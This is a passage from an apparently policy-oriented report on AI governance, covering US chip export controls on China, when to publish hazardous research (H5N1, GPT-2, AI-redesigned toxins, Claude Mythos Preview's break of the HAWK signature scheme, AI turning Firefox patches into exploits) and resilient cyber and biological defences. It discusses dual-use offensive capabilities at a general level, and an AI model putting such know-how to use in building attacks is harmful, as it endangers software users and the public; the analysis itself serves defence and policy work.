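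Huawei estimated that its stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would last a full year, according to a TrendForce summary. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. The month's notice therefore delayed much of the rule's effect on Huawei by a year or more.

Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking equipment, helped by differences between US and allied controls. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch manufacturers from its equipment rules and relies on their governments to pass similar ones. According to Patel and colleagues, those governments often act six months later or not at all, and Chinese buyers can order several years' worth of machines in the meantime. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, although much of that was for factories it was already building. An equipment stockpile can weaken a control for longer than a memory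 stockpile can, because the machines keep making chips for years.

The Chinese memory maker CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, the American list of organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. The United States then left it off the list, and no rule followed to limit what CXMT could buy next.

Nvidia created another kind of gap by designing chips that fell just under the limits. The H800 complied with the controls of October 2022, and Chinese companies could buy it until the United States tightened them a year later. Its successor, the H20, does far fewer operations per second than the restricted H100 but has more memory, which makes it good at running models. The United States banned the H20 in 2025 and then said it would grant licences. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell at least several hundred thousand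 H20s from its existing inventory. When rules may change within months, customers have good reason to buy as many chips as they can while sales are legal.

### Smuggling and renting

Stockpiling is legal if the buyer takes delivery before the rule applies. Smuggling breaks a rule already in force, so an earlier rule would not have prevented it, though better enforcement might have.

Legal stockpiling and violations of export controls can look alike from outside. Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Patel and colleagues count this as a violation of the controls. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo.

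Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, up to the end of 2025, smugglers brought AI chips into China with the total computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing in the country. Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

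Such a wide range makes export controls hard to plan, because the size of the stock determines how much a late rule can achieve. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

Renting differs from both because the chips stay abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models in the United States on an American company's cloud, according to Patel and colleagues. They point out that a government can cut off rented access, which it can't do with chips that are already in China. A late rule against renting can therefore still take away computing power that customers already have, though the customers keep any models they have finished training.

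### The rules as of December 2026

| Date | Change | Effect on supply to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Stops legal sales of the most powerful chips |
| November 2023 | Wider chip controls take effect | Stops sales of the H800 and covers Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Cuts off legal purchases after a month of very large shipments |
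| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | None in practice, since the government never enforced it |
| January 2026 | Individual review of licences for H200-class chips | Allows some sales that the government would previously have refused |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Restricts large-scale renting abroad |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the second of these in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have gone much further, adding worldwide licensing for chips and a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that framework, but did not formally rescind it for another 18 months.

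In the meantime, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* describes, for example, how BIS had to confirm that sellers still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, a requirement dating from November 2023. Such uncertainty can work like a gap in the rules, because a seller who believes a requirement has lapsed may go ahead with the sale.

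The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must show that American customers will not face delays, have an independent laboratory test the chips, and keep sales to China at no more than half of the product's sales in the United States. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies China had at the end of 2025. Restoring the ban later would not recover those chips.

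The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS made it public. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Epoch AI says that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Small projects can therefore stay below the threshold, but a frontier training run in a single data centre or several linked ones would exceed it.

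Unusually for an export control, the rule also affects chips that are already in place. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies before November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it keeps serving them without one, it could face restrictions on future exports, so the United States is using access to new chips to influence how old ones are used. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge. The 90 days also give Chinese laboratories time to finish training runs on rented chips, much as buyers can stockpile chips before a control takes effect.

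Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes exemptions for American-headquartered companies that file monthly reports, and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

Congress may go further. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China and having the Commerce Department track chips. BIS can change its own rule fairly quickly, so a law would make the restriction harder to reverse. But a long public debate also gives buyers advance warning, as it did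 with HBM.

### A frozen stock in a growing world

Suppose a country makes no chips of its own and owns 10% of the world's AI computing capacity when a perfect export control takes effect. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the country's share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

The same chips can still train better models over time. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. The table is based on three assumptions: training today's best model would take the country's entire stock of chips 60 days, the largest training runs elsewhere grow as fast as world capacity, and the country learns every new method immediately.

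| Time since the control | Share of world capacity | Days to match the original model | Days to match the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 year | 4% | 10 | 150 |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 1.7 | 375 |
| 3 years | 0.6% | 0.3 | 938 |

Whether a late control is worth having depends on whether its target is a fixed capability or the frontier, a distinction Toner draws. If the target is a fixed capability, such as the original model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, the control gives little protection after the first year or two, because by then the country could train an equivalent model in less than two days, or in 60 days with one thirty-sixth of its chips. If the aim is to stop the country from matching the newest models, the control becomes more effective every year.

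China's stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents is still growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 more in 2026, which would increase the stock by about 44%. If it kept growing at that rate, a 10% share would fall to 5.8% after one year and 3.3% after two, more slowly than if the stock were frozen. A 10% starting share is realistic, as Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there.

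### Evidence that late controls still bite

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to compare it with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

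China has plenty of electricity, so Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weaker and less efficient chips to the export controls. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and a company can spread its chips over many sites. Still, it is consistent with the national figures and suggests that controls can limit large projects even when a country has had years to prepare.

The shortage has also affected Chinese laboratories. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was deliberately running its R1 model slowly for users to save computing power. They also wrote that a lack of computing power had so far kept Alibaba and Moonshot from producing large models that handled more than text. The remote-access rule may now slow such laboratories further. Because Moonshot publishes its weights, any delay to its models would also give defenders outside China more time.

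The rule has already affected cloud companies. By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). The total reflects how much computing Chinese customers had hoped to rent, but not how much of it they will replace.

### Better methods on the same chips

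DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a laboratory overcoming the controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares its 2.79 million hours of chip time with the 30.84 million hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a model with similar or worse performance. DeepSeek used about one eleventh of the hours, on slower chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and the two models differ in many other ways.

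DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023. Its success therefore shows the harm of setting controls late as much as the limits of strict controls. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips. Patel and colleagues add that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

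Some kinds of better methods can make up for missing chips more than others. Sanderson and colleagues call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at a large scale but does little, or even harm, at a small one. They measure each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the computing the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the computing the new method needs to reach it.

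In tests on small language models, three compute-independent methods produced a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range; rotary embeddings, which help it keep track of word order; and FlashAttention, which moves less data in and out of memory. A developer could use all three without any new chips. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and only matched the older methods in larger ones.

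Their evidence for large compute-dependent gains therefore comes from other people's results. They estimate a gain of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models, and about 7-fold for "mixture of experts", which activates only part of a network for each word. One of the researchers guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He concludes that export controls slow progress by making such methods harder to discover and test, but do not stop it.

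That conclusion calls for caution because the test models had only about 165 million parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, and the study left out reinforcement learning and the computing done when a model runs. Tom Davidson also objects that researchers may be able to use small experiments to predict which methods will work at a large scale. Josephson replies that a leading laboratory's "small" experiments may still use hundreds of H100s.

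A country can also use methods it didn't discover. DeepSeek's most important techniques were compute-dependent, and it had enough chips to benefit from them. China's current stock of chips is far larger than one such training run needs. Export controls imposed after a stock has built up can hinder the search for methods that work only at an even greater scale, but they can't take away the benefit of methods that are already public.

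### Do controls speed up domestic substitution?

Many critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that the controls will have no effect once it has. Some evidence supports this. Huawei became the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment within two years of the first controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

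Huawei has also adapted faster than some analysts expected. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascend processors in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million. Half of these are the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei apparently designed to work with slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. This chip processes a user's prompt well but is less suited to generating the reply, which depends more on fast memory.

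Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's share could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company cannot meet demand even in China.

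It is also unclear how much of China's effort to make its own chips was caused by the controls. Patel and colleagues point out that China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before 2022, and they argue that it would buy Nvidia chips only as a stopgap until its own factories were ready. The controls have probably made the effort more urgent and increased spending on it. But the objection holds only if the extra domestic production exceeds the foreign chips China has lost, and on Epoch AI's figures that is very unlikely before 2030.

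The individual controls will weaken at different times. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Restrictions on the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, should last longer, because China is unlikely to have its own before 2030. A government that can negotiate only one new restriction with its allies should probably restrict equipment that China cannot yet make, with every supplier country starting on the same day. Each year of delay lets buyers install more machines that could still be making chips in the 2030s.

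## Deciding whether to publish hazardous research findings

Publishing a research finding, like releasing a model's weights, cannot be undone, but fewer people usually review the decision. A small team decides whether to post a paper, or a journal editor decides whether to accept one, sometimes within days.

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds (see *Types of information hazards*). In a data hazard, the danger is in the specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without the specifics. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something that is already known. Cutting the methods out of a paper removes only the data hazard.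 Readers still learn that the result is achievable, which may save a competent group a long search.

### One discloser is enough

Suppose that 20 laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery. Each is careful, with only a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. To keep that below 10%, each laboratory's chance of making the mistake would have to be less than about 1 in 190.

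When careful, well-meaning people estimate a danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate publishes, and that person may have made the largest error. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Their remedy is for each person to give weight to what others in the same position have decided. A researcher who learns that colleagues have held back a similar result should at least ask them why.

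### What to ask before release

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of science, so a finding that helps attackers more may still be worth publishing.

Publication does less harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models software companies, their users and a hacker, concludes that disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. AI is making that search easier, which strengthens the case for disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept the related excuse that another group will soon publish the same result.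 They want researchers to ask what the whole field should do, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that others will.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Those who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it themselves. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment or years of experience.

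The decision also depends on what defenders can do with a warning. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. But when a researcher published a weakness in 2003 in the master-key systems that many offices and apartment buildings use, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A warning also helps little if defenders already knew about the problem.

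Researchers can choose who gets which parts of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe list these parts as basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Leaving out the code and tools mostly hinders the least skilled attackers, and perhaps not for long, because a paper often prompts other people to build the tools. The details of a flaw should go first to whoever can fix it, while everyone else may need to know only that they should install the fix.

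### How long to wait for a fix

Security researchers usually tell the company responsible for a flaw first and publish later. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu model this delay as a protected period set by a public body. Companies tend to release patches later than would be best for society because their customers bear much of the harm. A shorter protected period pushes companies to release patches sooner.

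A simple calculation shows when secrecy is worthwhile. Suppose a company needs f years to produce a fix in private, and attackers find the flaw themselves at a hazard rate of λ a year. Attackers will then know about the flaw for an expected f − (1 − e^(−λf))/λ years before the fix is ready. If the researchers publish at once, attackers know from the first day, but publicity may speed up the fix. The table shows how quickly the fix would have to arrive for immediate publication to be the better choice.

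| Time to a fix in private | Attackers need 2 years on average | Attackers need 6 months | Attackers need 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Under 1 day | 2 days | 11 days |
| 90 days | 5 days | 19 days | 61 days |
| 1 year | 78 days | 207 days | 335 days |

Publicity will rarely cut a 90-day repair to five days, so a researcher who expects attackers to be slow should keep quiet until the fix is ready. If the fix takes a year and attackers need a month, publicity only has to shorten the repair by 30 days to be worthwhile. This calculation assumes that attackers can use a published finding immediately and that the company works steadily in private. Arora, Telang and Xu give good reason to doubt the second assumption, so even a private report should come with a deadline.

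### H5N1: a dangerous result with no quick fix

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

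The split did not work, because public health laboratories wanted the details to look for similar changes in wild viruses, and no system existed for giving them only to those laboratories. Fouchier had also already described the work at a conference. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The board reversed its advice in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

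Shevlane and Dafoe cite research on making pathogens as a field where publication may do little for defence, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. The H5N1 papers did offer defenders better surveillance, but the board had to weigh this benefit after the experiments were finished and the manuscripts had been submitted to journals. Before the work began, reviewers could have considered whether to do it at all, or arranged a way to share the details.

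### GPT-2: a delay with no patch at the end

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and finished in November. Before then, two master's students at Brown University had published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the disclosure of software flaws, where a delay of about one month is often enough.

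Shevlane and Dafoe think this comparison is misleading. Waiting a month to disclose a software flaw makes sense because a patch usually follows, but no patch can stop people from believing a fake review. OpenAI's delay could only allow time to study misuse and build detection tools. That might have justified waiting a few months, but the students' replication shows that one company had little control over when such a model became available. GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards, so the lack of a disaster after its release is no guide to what would happen with a dangerous model.

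### Screening for dangerous DNA: fixing first

While preparing for a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign a known toxin. Nearly all the sequences they sent to four DNA synthesis companies passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025). A National Security Council official read their paper at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

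*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) came out in *Science* only after updated screening software was in use. The researchers had spent almost two years working on the fixes with the companies and other specialists. GlobalSpec reports that the new software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. It missed the other 3%, but nobody knows whether those proteins would work, because the researchers tested only computer predictions.

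*Science* also let the team keep the most sensitive data and code out of the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds them and checks who is asking before it grants access. This arrangement, which the H5N1 researchers did not have, let the team publish its results while restricting access to its methods.

During the long silence, screening companies outside the group had no reason to repair a weakness they did not know about. The repair may also need to be repeated. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that current software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has made yet remains a significant challenge.

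### HAWK, and a harder case in December

Anthropic could publish much more freely in July 2026, because nobody was using HAWK, the system its model had broken. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

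Based on figures in The Hacker News (2026), that reduces the job to under four hours on a large server. The full-size versions remained impractical to attack. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson still calls the result a meaningful break, because it lowers the next larger size's estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its finding in June, then published the method and alerted the standard's public mailing list on 28 July. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK. Publication gave attackers no systems to target, and the problem could be fixed by not adopting the scheme.

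Anthropic had also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in cryptography already in use, and just over four months later it had to decide. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government but withheld their methods, the exact dates and the names of the affected algorithms.

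The companies can withhold so much because defenders can act without the details. The new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, so an organisation that moves to them is protected whichever algorithm it uses now. But Anthropic and OpenAI themselves do not expect to finish moving until the first half of 2027, and organisations with older equipment may need much longer. Moving also cannot protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded. Writing about quantum computers, Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some data collected today could still do damage if someone decrypts it a decade from now.

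Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which is a reason to doubt that the secret will last. A third may find them too, particularly now that everyone knows from the announcement that there is something to look for.

Outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is. On 2 December three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The article objects that this knowledge is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should be able to replace any algorithm quickly. That ability would shorten the next fix, whatever its cause.

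### When the fix gives the flaw away

The usual practice of disclosing a flaw once a fix exists relies on attackers taking longer to study the fix than users take to install it. The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI suggests that this assumption is no longer safe. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements in the code it publishes ahead of each update, but that GLM-5.3 worked out by itself which changes mattered for security. Its fastest successful attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

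Firefox now ships an update every week. If fixes appeared evenly through the week and each went out in the next update, an attacker who needed two days to turn a fix into an attack would be ready before the update for 71% of fixes, and one who needed 12 hours would be ready for 93%. Users who install the update late stay exposed for longer.

Keeping source code private helps less than it used to, because AI models are getting better at reconstructing it from the finished program. In Anthropic's tests on Windows, Mythos Preview completed eight attacks before the first device would have installed the patch automatically, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. Even Microsoft's automatic service takes seven days to reach 90% of registered devices.

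A fix in public code also reveals the flaw, so the protected period should last until most users have installed the update. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, to move them from test versions to users faster, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. For an open-source project, this means giving up some outside review of its most sensitive changes. Many researchers withhold only the written explanation of a flaw for a few weeks after a patch, which now protects users less than it used to.

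The experiment has limits. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so reading the fixes was not enough. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Epoch AI published the study two days later. By the study's reasoning, that left little time for people who update late, though criminals learn less from a general account of an attack than from the fix.

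### The case for openness

The argument for publishing is strongest in software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months of expensive work finding a single bug, but that defenders can find every bug if AI makes them all cheap to find. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that companies can write patches and get them to users quickly. That condition may fail because of the patch gap, the delay before fixes reach users.

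Secrecy also means that fewer people check the result. Anthropic's researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that another of Mythos Preview's attacks, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, was correct. When the process is open, outside researchers can find fatal errors before anyone relies on a system. For example, researchers broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for a post-quantum standard, in an hour on a laptop. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

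These are good reasons to keep secrecy short and to tell more defenders, but they depend on a fix being possible. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that openness improves security less in AI research than in software, and it may help even less with a pathogen that has no vaccine. A researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the maintainers immediately, set a deadline, and publish the methods once most users have the update. When no fix is expected soon, the methods should stay restricted, a named body should decide who may see them, and the restriction should have a review date.

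### Limits on biological training data

Biological data raises a newer form of this problem, because an AI model may learn dangerous skills from data that no human could use. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA sequences but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As intended, the model did little better than chance at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, but this also made it nearly useless to people who study those viruses to design vaccines. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on public virus sequences.

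Filtering worked better for text in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, who removed documents related to biological threats before training. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material and lost no noticeable ability in unrelated subjects. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the filter protects only against people who don't already have it.

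Both results suggest that restricting rare data matters more than restricting data anyone can download. In 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would leave most biological data open. They would control access to a small share of new data, such as measurements linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Scientists would have to apply for access and wait, which is hardest for small laboratories, and other teams would find it harder to repeat their work. The controls would have to be in place before laboratories publish the measurements, because they could not restrict copies already in public databases.

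## Building defences that still work after capabilities spread

Controls on biological data, like those on weights and chips, become much less effective once copies get out. By contrast, a hospital with a working offline copy of its records can restore them after an attack, regardless of which model the attacker used or how they got it. Defences that protect targets, restrict physical materials or speed up recovery stay useful because they don't depend on who has a model. Many also work against attackers who don't use AI, so the money isn't wasted if a dangerous capability arrives later than expected.

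### One attack from start to finish

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts such defences by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly to attempt. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

The paper's example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, tailored to deceive a particular person. The criminal wants to steal an arms manufacturer's files and sell them to a foreign state. The state could then copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and people might eventually die as a result.

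The manufacturer can avoid some attempts by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against the emails that still arrive, it can train staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought. The false documents have to be on the server before the thief arrives, even though they take effect late in the attack. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state, because stolen designs are often hard to use without people who know how to build the weapon.

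Measures at different stages multiply each other's effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals send a company 1,000 emails a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Halving the number of emails, the success rate and the cost of each success would cut it to $1.25 million. But if AI then let criminals send ten times as many emails, the loss would rise to $12.5 million, more than before the company took these measures. Defences that still work against many attempts, such as the second person's approval, therefore become more valuable as attacks become easier to launch.

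### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them is the cyber defence that AI has changed most. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
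| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check. Human review is the slowest step before reporting, so a faster model would mostly lengthen the queue.

Repairs are slower still. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that 421 flaws had been repaired by early September, although Anthropic's own detailed ledger then listed only 202. Going by the higher figure, maintainers repaired 208 more in about two months. At that pace, they would need about three and a half years to repair the other 4,458 flaws they knew about. The pace may well pick up, since many of the reports are recent, and maintainers will decide that some flaws don't need a repair.

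Maintainers also need to know which flaws to repair first, and the models' ratings are a poor guide. In an earlier Anthropic update covering 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers agreed with the rating for 62.4%. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, found a wider gap in the later ledger. Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. A volunteer with one free evening a week would probably gain more from accurate ratings than from another hundred reports.

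A software repair protects users only after they install it. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the boom in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so installation was already getting slower before the extra repairs arrived. Governments can demand much faster action on a few urgent flaws. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta's *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (2026) reported a two-day deadline for flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password.

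Removing a whole class of flaws spares defenders from having to fix each one before attackers exploit it. Most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are memory-handling errors, which the programming language C allows and the newer language Rust largely prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an American government project, TRACTOR, that aims to translate C programs into Rust automatically. Translating the world's important software would take years, and each translation needs testing, but attackers with better models could not bring those errors back.

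### Gold Eagle

The American clearinghouse Gold Eagle is meant to get repairs sooner to the people who need them. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and it opened in mid-July. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking reports of flaws. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Department of War.

The clearinghouse opened within six weeks, but apparently without enough staff. Reports arrive through a system at Carnegie Mellon University. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the security specialist Katie Moussouris says the university's coordination centre lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. She also warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for hackers. Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will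 probably keep reporting first to the maintainers of the affected software. Companies also have reasons to stay away. A lawyer quoted by Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, warns that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were more hopeful about the last step, telling people that a patch exists and what to do with it. The government knows which industries criminals and foreign states are targeting, so it can tell a water company which patch is urgent. If the company's custom-built control system can't take the patch, the government can suggest another way to reduce the risk. Gold Eagle could also press software companies to release patches faster. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches came out an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit.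 Adding Verizon's 43 days for installation gives a typical exposure of about seven weeks. The figures come from different data, so the sum is rough, but they suggest that installing patches faster would save more time than releasing them faster.

Alex Stamos, a security executive, would rather the government restaff CISA, which Congress had already given this job. Moussouris wants Gold Eagle to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped.

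### Recovering from attacks that succeed

Some attacks will get through, so organisations also need to limit how far an intruder can go and how long the disruption lasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as dividing networks into separate parts, keeping backup systems for critical work, and storing copies of data offline so victims can rebuild without paying a ransom.

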